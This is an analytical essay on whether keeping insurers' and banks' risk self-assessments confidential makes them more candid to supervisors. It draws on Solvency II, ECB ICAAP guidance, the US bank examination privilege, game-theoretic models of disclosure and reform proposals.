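# Does confidentiality make corporate risk self-assessments more candid?

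## What a risk self-assessment is and what would count as candor

A risk self-assessment is a firm's own written account of the risks it faces, how well it controls them and what could go wrong. Insurers and banks in many countries must produce one for their supervisor, a public authority that continuously oversees individual firms, reads their private reports and can impose requirements on them. The public does not see these reports. Supporters of keeping them confidential argue that a firm writes more frankly when only its supervisor reads them. Some critics argue that publication would discipline firms better, and others that the audience matters less than the penalties a firm faces and the checks it expects. To test these claims, we need to know what the reports contain, what confidentiality protects a firm from and what a candid report would look like.

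Supervisors ask firms to assess themselves because firms know more about their own risks than supervisors do. An insurer's underwriters know which policies they priced too low, and its IT staff know which system nearly failed last month. A supervisor sees the accounts, the regulatory returns and whatever its inspectors find. It also works with general rules, which fit unusual firms badly. In the European Union, for example, the law sets each insurer's minimum capital with a standard formula, unless the insurer has approval to use its own model. During the financial crisis, banking supervisors saw the harm such gaps can do. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, says in its guide to bank self-assessments that many risks had too little capital behind them because banks had identified and assessed them poorly (ECB 2026, first page).

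The firm's interests differ from the supervisor's. Shareholders bear the cost of holding extra capital, while policyholders, depositors and sometimes taxpayers share the losses if the capital runs out. Managers who admit a weakness invite questions, instructions and expense. Under Solvency II, the EU's regime for insurers, supervisors must review both the risks a firm faces and its ability to assess them, according to *The Standard Formula* (2024), a guide by the law firm Skadden. An insurer that writes "we do not understand this risk" therefore reveals both a risk and a weakness in its ability to assess risk.

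### How insurers do it: the ORSA

The insurers' version is the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, or ORSA. Its definition varies by country, and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), the global standard-setter, gathers several versions in its *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026). The American definition calls the ORSA a "confidential internal assessment" of an insurer's material risks and of whether its capital can support them. The European definition doesn't mention confidentiality and covers all the procedures by which an insurer identifies, manages and reports its risks and works out how much capital it needs.

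In an example from the IAIS, risk managers run the assessment with compliance staff and actuaries, and the head of the actuarial function can validate the results independently. A risk management committee then challenges the results, the board and its risk committee approve the internal capital targets, the chief risk officer approves the final report, and internal audit gives an opinion on whether everyone followed the procedure. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, expects more from the board. Under the guidelines in its *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015), the board steers the assessment, challenges its results and approves a written policy for carrying it out.

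Article 45 of the Solvency II directive, reproduced in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, requires an insurer to assess at least its overall solvency needs given its own risk profile and strategy, its continuous compliance with the capital rules, and how far its risks depart from the assumptions behind its capital requirement. The report to the supervisor must also state the methods and main assumptions. Where the departures are significant, the EU regulation's article headed *Own-risk and solvency assessment supervisory report* requires the report to quantify the measurable risks that the capital requirement misses. The amended directive on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, adds an analysis of the wider economy and, for insurers with material exposure to climate change, at least two long-term climate scenarios. It keeps the yearly schedule for most insurers but lets small, simple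 ones report every two years.

The detailed guidelines may soon shrink, though the duties in Article 45 do not depend on them. EIOPA's *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) proposed cutting thirteen sets of guidelines, including the ORSA set. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, a summary for Europe's actuarial association, counted around 83 proposed deletions out of 294 guidelines, with the revised sets due to take effect on 30 January 2027.

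The insurer sends the report to its supervisor at least once a year. The Dutch central bank (DNB) prescribes no form for it, so that insurers can fit it to their own business (*Solvency II*, 2023). In the practice the IAIS describes, reviewers work through a checklist, compare the figures with the financial statements and the report with last year's, and send the insurer a letter listing strengths and points to improve.

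How the supervisor can respond to an ORSA bears directly on candor. The supervisor can impose a capital add-on, extra capital that a firm must hold because of weaknesses found in it, even though Article 45 appears to reassure the writer by barring the use of the ORSA to calculate a capital requirement. Article 37, in EIOPA's *Capital add-on*, allows add-ons only in exceptional circumstances and by a reasoned decision. One ground is a risk profile that departs significantly from the standard formula's assumptions, and Article 45 requires the insurer to report on that same departure. Another is weak governance, and the test in EIOPA's *Assessment of a significant deviation as regards the governance* refers to the section of the directive that contains the ORSA rules. An honest ORSA can therefore supply evidence for an add-on, as can a poor one.

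### How banks do it: the ICAAP

Banks carry out an equivalent exercise, the Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP). The ECB expects the bank's management body, roughly its board, to approve the key elements, including the list of material risks, the methods for measuring them, and the stress tests. Business lines, risk and compliance staff, and internal audit each review the process, and they compare past estimates with what happened, which the ECB calls back-testing. Each year the management body signs a capital adequacy statement, a short document giving its view of whether the bank has enough capital and why.

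The assessment looks ahead at least three years, under a baseline and adverse scenarios, and from two perspectives. In the normative perspective, the bank projects the ratios that the regulator requires. In the economic perspective, it estimates what its assets are really worth, including losses that the accounts do not yet show. In its *ECB clarification on ICAAPs and ILAAPs*, the ECB (2026) asks banks to send the key documents to their joint supervisory team, the officials assigned to each bank, by 15 March, and to send new or revised internal documents as they come into use. The package includes a reader's manual in which the bank confirms that the material is complete and explains any omissions.

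The ECB wants the documents a bank already uses, not a special report. In principle this favors candor, because those documents were written for colleagues who needed the facts, although staff know the ECB will see them and can write accordingly. EIOPA's guidelines list an internal report and a supervisory report as separate items, which leaves room for the two to describe the same risks differently.

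The ICAAP also affects capital more directly. It feeds into the ECB's yearly review of each bank and into Pillar 2, the bank-specific capital that the supervisor sets on top of the general minimum. An insurer risks an add-on only in exceptional circumstances, whereas a bank's self-assessment is regularly used in setting its capital. If fear of the reader makes firms cautious, the effect should be stronger in banks, though a bank that goes through the same review every year may also be less alarmed by an unwelcome finding.

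Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write a counterpart called a risk report, in which they assess the serious harms their models could cause and the safeguards against them. Some risk reports are public and others are confidential. An embedded assessment is instead a review by outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its staff, systems and internal documents.

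### Three protections under one name

People who call a report confidential may mean that the public cannot read it, that nobody can use it against the firm in court, or that the supervisor will not punish the firm for what it contains. A firm can have any one of these protections without the others.

European law strongly protects what insurers tell their supervisors in confidence. Article 64 of Solvency II, in EIOPA's *Professional secrecy*, forbids supervisors' current and former staff to pass on confidential information except "in summary or aggregate form" that hides which insurer it concerns. But some consequences of an ORSA can still become public. Under the amended directive, an insurer's yearly public report must show any capital add-on separately, with a concise justification. Readers would learn that the supervisor had found something wrong, and roughly what, without seeing the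 ORSA.

Protection is weaker in court. Article 64 makes an exception for cases under criminal law. If an insurer has gone bankrupt or is in compulsory liquidation, confidential information may also be disclosed in civil or commercial proceedings, unless it concerns outsiders who tried to rescue the firm. Protection therefore weakens after a failure, when creditors most want to know what the managers had written. Article 64 also binds only the supervisor's staff and the auditors and experts who act for it, so other law determines whether a litigant can obtain the insurer's own copy. In American bank supervision, by contrast, a bank may not disclose confidential supervisory information without the regulator's consent.

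Neither secrecy nor court rules protect a firm from its supervisor. The IAIS lists this among the challenges of the ORSA, because insurers must reveal emerging risks and solvency projections, and supervisors must build enough trust for them to do so "without fear of punitive regulatory actions". That trust depends on the supervisor's conduct and gives the insurer no legal right. So a set of bland confidential reports would not refute the theory that firms hold back in public, because the firms may also have been holding back from the supervisor.

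### Five signs of candor

Candor here means the degree to which a report states what the firm knows against its own interest, specifically enough for someone to check it or act on it. Its opposite in practice is boilerplate, generic text that could appear unchanged in another firm's report or in last year's. An invented pair of sentences from a small home insurer shows the difference. The boilerplate version reads:

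> We take a prudent approach to flood risk, which we monitor closely and mitigate through reinsurance, and our exposure remains within our risk appetite.

The candid version reads:

> A repeat of the 2013 flood would cut our solvency ratio from 180% to 90%, because our reinsurance stops at €60 million. Our model has underestimated flood claims three years running, and in March the board stopped selling new policies in the valley.

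The solvency ratio compares an insurer's capital with the capital it must hold, so 90% means a shortfall. The two percentages come from the IAIS note's hypothetical property insurer, which seems to have ample capital until a claims shock. The rest is made up.

**Specific statements.** The flood, the €60 million limit and the month of the board's decision are specific to one insurer in one year, whereas any insurer could have written the boilerplate sentence in any year. To help spot boilerplate, the IAIS suggests making insurers submit the report with tracked changes against the previous one. Specificity is the easiest sign to fake, since a writer can fill pages with precise figures about things that do not matter.

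One form of candor is an admission against interest, a statement that could harm the firm or the people making it. An insurer that reports "Our model has underestimated flood claims three years running" could lose money, and its chief actuary could lose standing. A remark that climate change may raise claims does not qualify, because it is true of the whole industry and does the insurer no harm. Some supervisors try to elicit such admissions. The UK's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority or PRA (2016), expects a firm that accepts a material risk to explain why. It also asks for reverse stress tests, in which the firm defines its own failure and then works out which events could cause it.

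One sign of candor is that the assessment gives its reader new facts. The supervisor probably knows the 180% from the insurer's regular returns, and may know the reinsurance limit. It is much less likely to know the model's record of errors. It learns nothing from the boilerplate sentence. The same disclosure can be new to the public but already known to the supervisor, so a researcher applying this test has to know what the supervisor had on file.

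One test of candor is whether a self-assessment agrees with what later came out. If an inspection finds that the model had been wrong for three years, or a flood exhausts the reinsurance at €60 million, the candid sentence holds up. The boilerplate sentence would almost always pass too, because it claims almost nothing that events could contradict. An assessment should be compared with what the firm knew when it wrote it, since an honest forecast can turn out badly wrong. The evidence also comes disproportionately from disasters, because inquiries and lawsuits rarely open the files of firms that came through unharmed.

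One sign of candor is that the assessment changes the firm's decisions. The insurer in the candid version gave up sales in the valley, while the phrase "within our risk appetite" doesn't commit anyone to do anything. The ECB looks for this sign when it asks banks to show where ICAAP results changed pay, product pricing or particular credit decisions, and the PRA regards a log of key decisions, with follow-up actions for named individuals, as useful evidence. Giving up business is harder to fake than a written claim. Still, a board may make a decision for other reasons and credit the assessment afterwards, and a firm can describe a danger honestly and then do nothing about it.

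An outsider who has only the text can judge the specific statements and make a reasonable guess about the admissions. Checking the other signs requires the supervisor's files, the firm's internal records or the passage of time, which is one reason direct evidence on candor is scarce.

### Concealment, incompetence and blind spots

Three kinds of insurer could have written the boilerplate sentence about floods. In the first, the risk manager knows about the model's errors and somebody strikes them from the draft. This is concealment, and it is the only one of the three cases that shows a lack of candor. The second insurer has nobody who can calculate what a flood would do to its capital, so it writes what insurers usually write. The third has a blind spot, either because its staff could do the calculation but have always assumed that reinsurance would cover a flood, or because its claims department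 has noticed the problem and the news has never reached the board.

The IAIS note, which is mainly for supervisors in emerging markets, reports many problems with skill and very few with concealment. Insurers at first tend to treat the ORSA as a compliance exercise. Those that lack experience or data often outsource the early reports and so fail to build their own expertise. Many struggle to show how their risk appetite relates to their strategy. Supervisory staff may not understand the purpose of the ORSA either, which leads to inconsistent reviews, and an insurer has little reason to write more than bland text if its supervisor accepts it. These problems are probably worse in new regimes than in old ones. But the ECB's account of weak risk identification and assessment before the financial crisis also fits ignorance at least as well as deceit.

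Internal documents are the best way to tell the cases apart. If the risk committee's minutes record the model's errors and the report to the supervisor omits them, the firm concealed something. If the minutes are no more detailed than the report, the supervisor can set the same flood scenario for every insurer, since the IAIS allows supervisors to dictate stress assumptions. A firm that then estimates its losses within a week had the skill to do so earlier. It may never have considered the question, or it may have preferred not to write the answer down. Interviews with its claims staff might show which.

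A promise of confidentiality can reduce concealment because managers have less to fear from disclosing what they know. It doesn't help managers who are unaware of a risk. Training helps an insurer that cannot calculate its risks, and a persistent outside reviewer helps one with a blind spot. The distinction between concealment and ignorance is less clear when a firm fears how its supervisor will respond to a risk. The firm may then avoid investigating it, so that it really doesn't know about the risk and neither its minutes nor its report mentions it.

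## The case that firms write more frankly when only supervisors read

American bank regulators have defended this view for decades, and judges have based the bank examination privilege on it. This legal rule lets regulators withhold their examiners' reports and opinions from people suing a bank.

### The bank examination privilege

The best-known defense of the privilege came out of a lawsuit against Fleet/Norstar, which owned several banks in New England. Shareholders accused its officers of making falsely optimistic statements about bad loans while the region's property market was collapsing. They wanted the reports that federal examiners had written about the company at the time. Fleet refused because federal rules forbade it to release them. The two agencies that held copies, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks,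 also refused. Saying that "everybody has it at the bank, except the shareholders," a trial judge ordered the agencies to hand over whatever they had already given Fleet.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992), where Judge D.H. Ginsburg called the privilege "firmly rooted in practical necessity". He wrote that supervisors comment and banks respond in an informal, more or less continuous exchange. Formal orders are rare. In 1991 the OCC supervised about 3,800 banks and issued 83 cease-and-desist orders. Supervisors therefore depend on what banks tell them. Managers must be "open and forthcoming" with examiners, and examiners must be frank in return, and the court thought both would be less so without the privilege. It also reasoned that giving a bank its own report could not weaken the protection, because the bank has to read the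 criticisms in order to fix the problems.

The privilege is narrower than the reasoning behind it, however. It protects the agencies' opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material. The court upheld the order to release the factual parts of examiners' notes of interviews with Fleet's staff, so shareholders could get what a banker told an examiner more easily than what the examiner thought of it. Judges may also override the privilege after weighing several factors, including the risk of "future timidity" among government employees. The court based its claim that secrecy makes bankers talk on earlier cases and its own understanding of supervision. It cited no evidence about how bankers had behaved with and without secrecy.

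Regulators' rules do more to keep a bank's words private. Dorsey's *The Bank Examination Privilege* (2017), a law firm's briefing, quotes the OCC's version of the ban on disclosure, under which examination records remain the agency's property. In a 1997 letter, the OCC explained that it had told a bank's lawyers not to produce twelve years of examination reports, even for a judge to review privately, because the privilege belongs to the agency.

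Officials had made the candor argument long before the Fleet case. Mathewson (1986), in *From Confidential Supervision to Market Discipline*, quotes an affidavit that the acting Treasury secretary gave in a case decided in 1955. The acting secretary said that if courts could demand examination reports, bank managements would become "reluctant to furnish to the Comptroller information desired by him". In 1999 the vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Andrew Hove, told Congress that banks need to know their information will stay "in the strictest confidence".

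### The fear of bank runs

The same affidavit contains a different argument, that the public would misunderstand the reports because it could not tell serious criticisms from trivial ones. This argument reflected a fear of runs, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. Mathewson retells a story published in 1908 about a newspaper report that an employee of a New York bank had fled with a large sum and that accountants were secretly working there at night to measure the theft. The employee was on sick leave and the supposed accountants were workmen repairing fixtures, but depositors ran on the bank anyway.

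True information can do the same damage. During the Depression the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency that lent to troubled banks, published the names of its borrowers. According to the economic historians Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, whom Mathewson cites, runs on those banks often followed, and banks that needed help became reluctant to ask for it.

Tahyar (2018), in *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, traces the secret bank examination to this period of rumors and panics, before federal deposit insurance existed. She thinks much of today's secrecy protects regulators from accountability.

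Fear of runs and concern for candor are separate reasons for secrecy. A regulator worried only about runs would keep reports secret even if bankers told examiners everything no matter who else read it. Fear of runs is also a weaker reason to keep insurers' reports secret, since most policyholders can't demand their money back on a bad rumor, though holders of some life policies can cash them in. Depression banks' reluctance to borrow is more relevant to self-assessments. Those banks avoided an agency that could help them because other people would learn of their trouble.

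### The insurers' clause

State law protects the confidentiality of US insurers' ORSA reports. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators draft common rules, wrote a model law on the ORSA for states to adopt. Its confidentiality clause exempts the ORSA report from open-records requests and from subpoenas in private lawsuits, but the state's insurance commissioner may still use the report in regulatory or legal action.

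The drafters justified confidentiality mainly on commercial grounds. They said the report contains proprietary information and trade secrets, and that publishing it could put the insurer at a disadvantage against its competitors. That concern is narrower than candor. An insurer might well leave its reinsurance limits out of a document that rivals will read but include them in a private one. The clause doesn't help an insurer that fears its commissioner, who reads the report either way.

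### Prescott's argument

Edward Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, explained why a supervisor might learn less about banks if it published its information. *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (Prescott, 2008) starts with the case for disclosure, which is that supervisors spend heavily to learn about banks, investors would value the same information, and sharing it would save duplicated work. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) restates his argument for keeping it secret for general readers.

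A supervisor depends partly on what a bank chooses to report, and reporting bad news hurts the bank even in private, because the supervisor will respond. If the supervisor then publishes what it learns, the reaction of investors and creditors hurts the bank further. A healthy bank doesn't mind, since its news is good, but a bank in trouble may keep quiet just when the supervisor most needs to hear from it.

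In a hypothetical example, a bank has found a pool of bad loans and must decide whether to tell its supervisor. Admitting the problem will cost $2 million in extra capital and repairs. If the bank hides the loans, examiners have a one-in-four chance of finding them and will then impose costs of $12 million. The bank admits the problem because hiding it would cost $3 million on average.

Now suppose the supervisor publishes its findings, and investors' reaction costs the bank another $4 million whenever the bad loans come to light. Admitting them now costs $6 million. Hiding them costs an average of $4 million, a quarter of $16 million, so the bank hides them. To make admission cost no more than hiding, the supervisor would have to raise its chance of finding the loans to at least 37.5%, or raise the cost it imposes on a bank caught hiding them to at least $20 million. Prescott and Slivinski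 conclude more generally that, with disclosure, the supervisor either gets worse information or spends more to collect it.

The conclusion in this example depends on the size of the market's reaction. If publication cost the bank only $1 million, admission would cost $3 million and hiding would cost $3.25 million on average, so the bank would still tell the truth.

Prescott also shows that the supervisor can't solve the problem by staying silent and letting banks publish their ratings if they wish. American examiners give each bank an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. If there are five banks, one at each rating, and all stay silent, investors who know only the average will treat every bank as a 3. The banks rated 1 and 2 gain by publishing, so they do. Investors now know that the silent banks average 4, so the bank rated 3 publishes too, and then the bank rated 4. Investors can then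 work out the last bank's rating even if it stays silent. Since voluntary publication reveals nearly as much as compulsory publication, Prescott defends the rules that forbid banks to reveal their ratings.

This reasoning assumes that a bank can't publish a false rating, because the supervisor issues it. A firm writes its own risk self-assessment, however, and could produce a more flattering version for the public. Investors would also have no official grade to compare across firms, so a strong firm might gain little from publishing. The pressure to disclose should therefore be weaker for an ORSA than for a bank's rating, unless the insurer can also publish its supervisor's comments.

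Prescott and Slivinski did support publishing the results of the 2009 stress tests of the 19 largest American banks, because those tests were meant to restore investors' confidence and could not do so in secret. They also acknowledged an argument that publication may push a supervisor to act early on a failing bank.

### When the supervisor's response is visible

Prescott's model keeps the supervisor's response secret along with the report. Berlin (2015), in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, asked what happens when investors can see the response, for example when a bank has to raise capital. In his model a weak bank that lies gets caught with probability *m*, the chance that the regulator's own model reveals the truth, and it must then raise capital. If the regulator doesn't catch it, it receives the treatment of a strong bank, which escapes a capital increase with probability *p*<sub>strong</sub>.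 A weak bank that confesses escapes with probability *p*<sub>weak</sub>. It will tell the truth only if

*p*<sub>weak</sub> ≥ (1 − *m*) × *p*<sub>strong</sub>

If strong banks never have to add capital and the regulator detects 70% of lies, it must let at least 30% of the banks that admit weakness carry on without more capital. If it detects only 30% of lies, it must spare at least 70%. To get candid reports, the regulator therefore has to offer leniency as well as secrecy, and investors, knowing this, charge banks more for their debt.

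Berlin found that publication is more likely to be better when the regulator's own model is inaccurate, because the regulator would have to be too lenient to get candid reports. In his model, confidentiality would always be better if regulators could punish lying very heavily, because they would give up almost nothing to get honest reports.

European insurers are partly in Berlin's situation, since investors can learn of a capital add-on even though the ORSA stays private.

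### Talk that nobody can check

Both models give the supervisor some chance of catching a lie, but much of a self-assessment is harder to check. An inspector can't easily disprove "our risk culture is strong", for example. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that take no resources to make, bind nobody and can't be verified.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the standard analysis of how an informed sender reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behavior alone, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' interests become more alike.

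Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bank knows what it will lose on its loans, and the supervisor knows only that the loss is between zero and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. The supervisor wants the bank to hold capital equal to the loss. The bank wants to hold $10 million less. If the supervisor believed exact figures from the bank, a bank that knew it would lose $50 million would report $40 million, and the supervisor would soon stop believing them.

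The bank can credibly report only whether the loss is below or above $70 million. The supervisor then sets capital at the middle of the reported range, which is $35 million or $85 million. A bank with a loss of exactly $70 million would like capital of $60 million, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the bank and the supervisor disagree about capital by only $2 million, the bank can credibly report which of five ranges the loss falls in. If they disagree by $25 million or more, the supervisor learns nothing from the report.

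In this example, the range for heavy losses is narrower than the range for light ones, so the supervisor learns more from a report of heavy losses. Keeping a report from investors can't make it precise if the firm and its supervisor disagree about how much capital is enough.

### One speaker, two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, added a second listener, which makes it possible to compare a private report with a public one. In their model, the speaker knows which of two conditions is true. Each listener chooses between two actions, and her best choice depends on the condition. The speaker's payoff is the sum of his payoffs from the two listeners' actions.

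For a firm that is either sound or weak, the model uses four numbers, which measure how much the firm gains by telling each audience the truth instead of lying in each condition. A negative number means the firm gains by lying. An audience can believe the firm only if the firm has no reason to lie in either condition. In public, the firm must tell both audiences the same thing, so its gains from the two audiences are added together for each condition. The numbers below are invented.

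| Who hears the firm | Gain from truth if sound | Gain from truth if weak | Can listeners believe it? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Supervisor alone | +3 | +2 | Yes |
| Investors alone | +4 | −5 | No |
| Both, in public | +7 | −3 | No |

Suppose a weak firm would admit its weakness to the supervisor in private, perhaps because early help is worth more to it than a light inspection. If the public could also read the report, the loss of cheap funding would outweigh that help, and the firm would claim to be sound whatever the truth. Neither the public nor the supervisor could then learn anything from the claim. Defenders of confidentiality have this case in mind, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. One example Farrell and Gibbons give is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the subject will read it.

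But if the −5 is changed to −1, the result reverses. The public total for a weak firm becomes +1, so the firm tells everyone the truth. Investors could not have believed the firm in private, but they can believe it in public, because a lie to them would also mislead the supervisor, which the firm doesn't want. The supervisor learns as much as before. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. In this model, confidentiality helps the supervisor only if a weak firm would lose more from the market's reaction than it gains by being honest with the supervisor.

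In other cases, only public statements are credible. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that wants its bond raters to think it is prosperous and its union to think it is poor.

| Who hears the firm | Gain from truth if prosperous | Gain from truth if poor | Can listeners believe it? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Bond raters alone | +3 | −2 | No |
| Union alone | −1 | +4 | No |
| Both, in public | +2 | +2 | Yes |

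If a firm addressed each audience separately, it would tell each one whatever suited the firm. When both are listening, it has reasons to mislead them in opposite directions, so it can't profit from lying. An insurer that claims to be short of money to the officials who approve its premiums, and financially strong to its investors, would be in a similar position.

In their two-condition model, a firm that would be honest with each audience in private will also be honest with both in public. But McLean (2008), in the master's thesis *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed for three kinds of speaker and found cases in which private statements convey information but no public statement is credible.

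Battaglini and Makarov tested the two-audience model in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (2010) on 48 Princeton students who played for money. A sender learned whether the hidden state was heads or tails and sent a message to one or two receivers, who then chose actions. Uninformative messages would be true about half the time. In the game built to produce subversion, senders told the truth 97% of the time to the friendly receiver alone and 80% of the time when a second receiver with opposed interests was also listening. In the game built like the bond raters and the union, senders told the truth 43% of the time to one receiver alone, 63% of the time to the other alone, and 94% of the time when both were listening.

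Publicity therefore raised honesty in some cases and lowered it in others, as the model predicts, although the fall was smaller than predicted. Trust fell much further. In the subversion game, the friendly receiver acted on the message 97% of the time in private but only 22% in public, even though most public messages were true. If supervisors behaved this way, publication could lead them to discount candid reports as well as evasive ones. But that is a large extrapolation from an experiment in which students exchanged one-word messages for a few dollars, with no reputation to protect and no penalty for lying.

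### What to look for

If confidentiality makes firms more candid, a firm's confidential report should be more specific and more self-critical than what it tells the public about the same risk at the same time. The comparison has to be within the same firm, because firms with confidential reports may have more to admit than firms without them. The difference should be largest among firms with bad news and among those that investors or depositors can hurt quickly, such as a bank that relies on short-term borrowing. Healthy firms should tell supervisors and the public much the same thing.

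A change in the rules would be a better test. If confidentiality makes firms more candid, their reports should become blander when regulators start publishing them. Officials' remarks should also become blander when their private discussions become public, as in the Federal Reserve's transcripts. Farrell and Gibbons suggest what this blandness might look like. With three possible conditions instead of two, a speaker in public may reveal one and describe the other two in the same way. An insurer might still say plainly that it is in excellent health, but use the same cautious paragraph for a manageable problem and a dangerous one.

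## The case that publication forces better reports

Critics of confidentiality expect it to make reports less candid. Only the supervisor reads a private report, so if the supervisor accepts vague text, nobody else can object. An investor who compared two insurers' published paragraphs on floods might notice that only one mentions the limit on its reinsurance. Critics add that secrecy protects supervisors who read a clear warning and do nothing. Most of these critics are writing about American bank examinations, where the secret documents are mainly the examiners' own, so their argument applies only partly to reports that firms write about themselves.

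### Hoenig's proposal

In *Should More Supervisory Information Be Publicly Disclosed?* (2003), Thomas Hoenig, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, considered three ways of telling investors more about banks. Examiners could check the accuracy of what banks already publish, as they had recently done at PNC, a large bank that restated its 2001 earnings after examiners objected to its accounting for loans it had sold to subsidiaries. Agencies could also publish the examiners' ratings, or banks could be required to publish the examiners' significant findings. Hoenig preferred the last option.

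Under Hoenig's proposal, examiners would first discuss serious findings, such as bad loans, weak internal controls or too little capital for the risks, with the bank's managers. They would try to agree on wording that made the severity clear without exposing customers. The bank would then publish the findings and its plans for dealing with them, or show that its existing reports already covered them. Hoenig wanted to start with listed banks, because securities law already requires them to disclose material news. He expected the prospect of publication to make managers deal with problems earlier.

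He was less comfortable with publishing ratings. A rating comes with little explanation, and investors might overreact to it. It can also be out of date, since examiners may keep a recovering bank's rating low so that they can keep watching the bank closely.

Hoenig (2016), by then vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), argued in *Remarks on Bank Supervision* that publishing findings would make supervisors accountable and harder for banks to capture. He recalled that regulators had issued guidance on commercial property loans before the 2008 crisis but backed down when the industry objected. He also complained that examiners stationed inside the largest banks rely on material prepared by management, so that supervision "too often becomes a self-assessment exercise".

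Hoenig thought that early disclosure prevents sudden crises, so the fear that it would destabilize weak banks was misplaced. He noted that shares in many of the largest banks were trading below book value (the value of a bank's equity in its accounts), and took this as a sign that investors already suspected they weren't being told everything. That is weak evidence, since shares also trade below book value when investors expect low profits.

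Negotiation over wording could undermine the proposal, because the bank wants to protect its share price and the examiners may want to avoid a dispute or questions about why they didn't act sooner. Both might settle for a phrase like "opportunities to strengthen controls". Hoenig also did not address Prescott's objection that a bank will tell its supervisor less if it expects the supervisor's findings to become public.

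Two financial economists, Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt, answered Prescott in 2024 in *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They point out that banks in Prescott's model have reasons to mislead the supervisor even when their reports stay confidential, so the supervisor needs penalties anyway, and that he leaves out the benefits of market discipline. They propose raising the penalties and publishing. But penalties work only where someone can later prove that the bank hid something.

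### How secrecy protects supervisors

Unlike Hoenig, Mehran and Spatt want supervisors to disclose ratings, mainly because they think supervisors act too late. Supervisors told them that examiners who fear being wrong sometimes wait several quarters to downgrade a bank, even when it is clearly in poor condition. With large banks, supervisors may instead warn more than once that a downgrade is coming. Mehran and Spatt's main example is Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors struggled for more than 18 months before it failed in 2023. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later commissioned an independent review, which also found that examiners were slow to act, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*.

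Silicon Valley Bank is an awkward example for advocates of publication, though. Mehran and Spatt concede that publishing the supervisors' assessments most likely wouldn't have helped, because the assessments were inadequate. The two are also too confident that disclosure doesn't cause runs. Part of their evidence is that no bank suffered a run after a leak showed that the OCC had rated 11 of 22 large banks only "fair" on operational risk and governance. But depositors can't tell from a count like this which banks to leave.

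Peter Conti-Brown, who was then writing a history of bank supervision, attacked secrecy more broadly in *The curse of confidential supervisory information* (Brookings, 2019). Under secrecy, customers may not know that their bank is cheating them even when supervisors do, and a well-run bank can't prove to investors that its examiners think well of it. Regulators have also refused historians access to some records that are more than a century old, and have destroyed others. Conti-Brown set out three options: abolish the category of confidential supervisory information, which was the most radical; publish ratings or redacted examination reports; or publish everything after a delay, as the Federal Reserve does with its monetary policy discussions after five years. He wanted a delay of years but said he would accept decades, because the current standard was "never".

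Delaying publication would probably reduce the harm to candor. Investors can't start a run over a weakness that a bank had twenty years ago, although its managers may still care about their reputations.

In 2025 three authors who usually disagree supported this argument: Stephen Gannon and Margaret Tahyar, who advise banks, and Graham Steele, a former Treasury official. In *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows*, they say that supervisors use secrecy to protect themselves. Some people suspect examiners of siding with banks and others suspect them of pursuing their own political goals, but outsiders can't find out who is right. The three still accept confidentiality for trade secrets, national security, and material that securities law doesn't require a firm to disclose.

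Gannon and colleagues also challenge the legal basis for the secrecy. In 1974, regulators began warning that disclosing examination reports without permission could be a crime under a law against stealing government property. But in *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court distinguished the government's interests as a regulator from its interests as a property owner. And after an FDIC employee took thumb drives holding copies of banks' plans for their own orderly failure, a court found that the agency had lost nothing of value except the drives. Gannon and colleagues want regulators to announce that they will stop treating this information as their property and stop pursuing criminal cases against bankers who disclose it.

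### What American regulators have proposed

Since then two regulators have proposed looser rules, mostly for banks' convenience. In late 2025 the FDIC was the only federal banking regulator that required banks to get permission before showing confidential supervisory information to their outside lawyers, according to Pryor Cashman's *Nofziger And Raice Recommend FDIC Modernize Rules Governing Confidential Supervisory Information* (2025). In June 2026 the FDIC proposed letting banks share the information with lawyers, auditors, service providers and a few potential merger partners who sign confidentiality agreements.

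The OCC made a similar proposal in August. It would also allow the release of confidential supervisory information after 25 years and remove the warning about criminal penalties (Simpson Thacher, *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information*, 2026). It was not yet final in October, when Meyerson and Allexon described what it would change in *OCC Plan May Bring Data Sharing Flexibility, Diligence Issues* (2026).

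Neither proposal would let the public read current examination reports. The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), a bulletin to banks, still defends secrecy as "necessary for the candid information exchange" between banks and the agency. Regulators are also protecting banks' confidential information more carefully. According to Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Adopt Coordinated Approach To Protect Highly Sensitive Information*, examiners may now read the most sensitive documents at the bank instead of taking copies, and the agencies have promised to tell a bank within 72 hours of discovering a material breach of its information.

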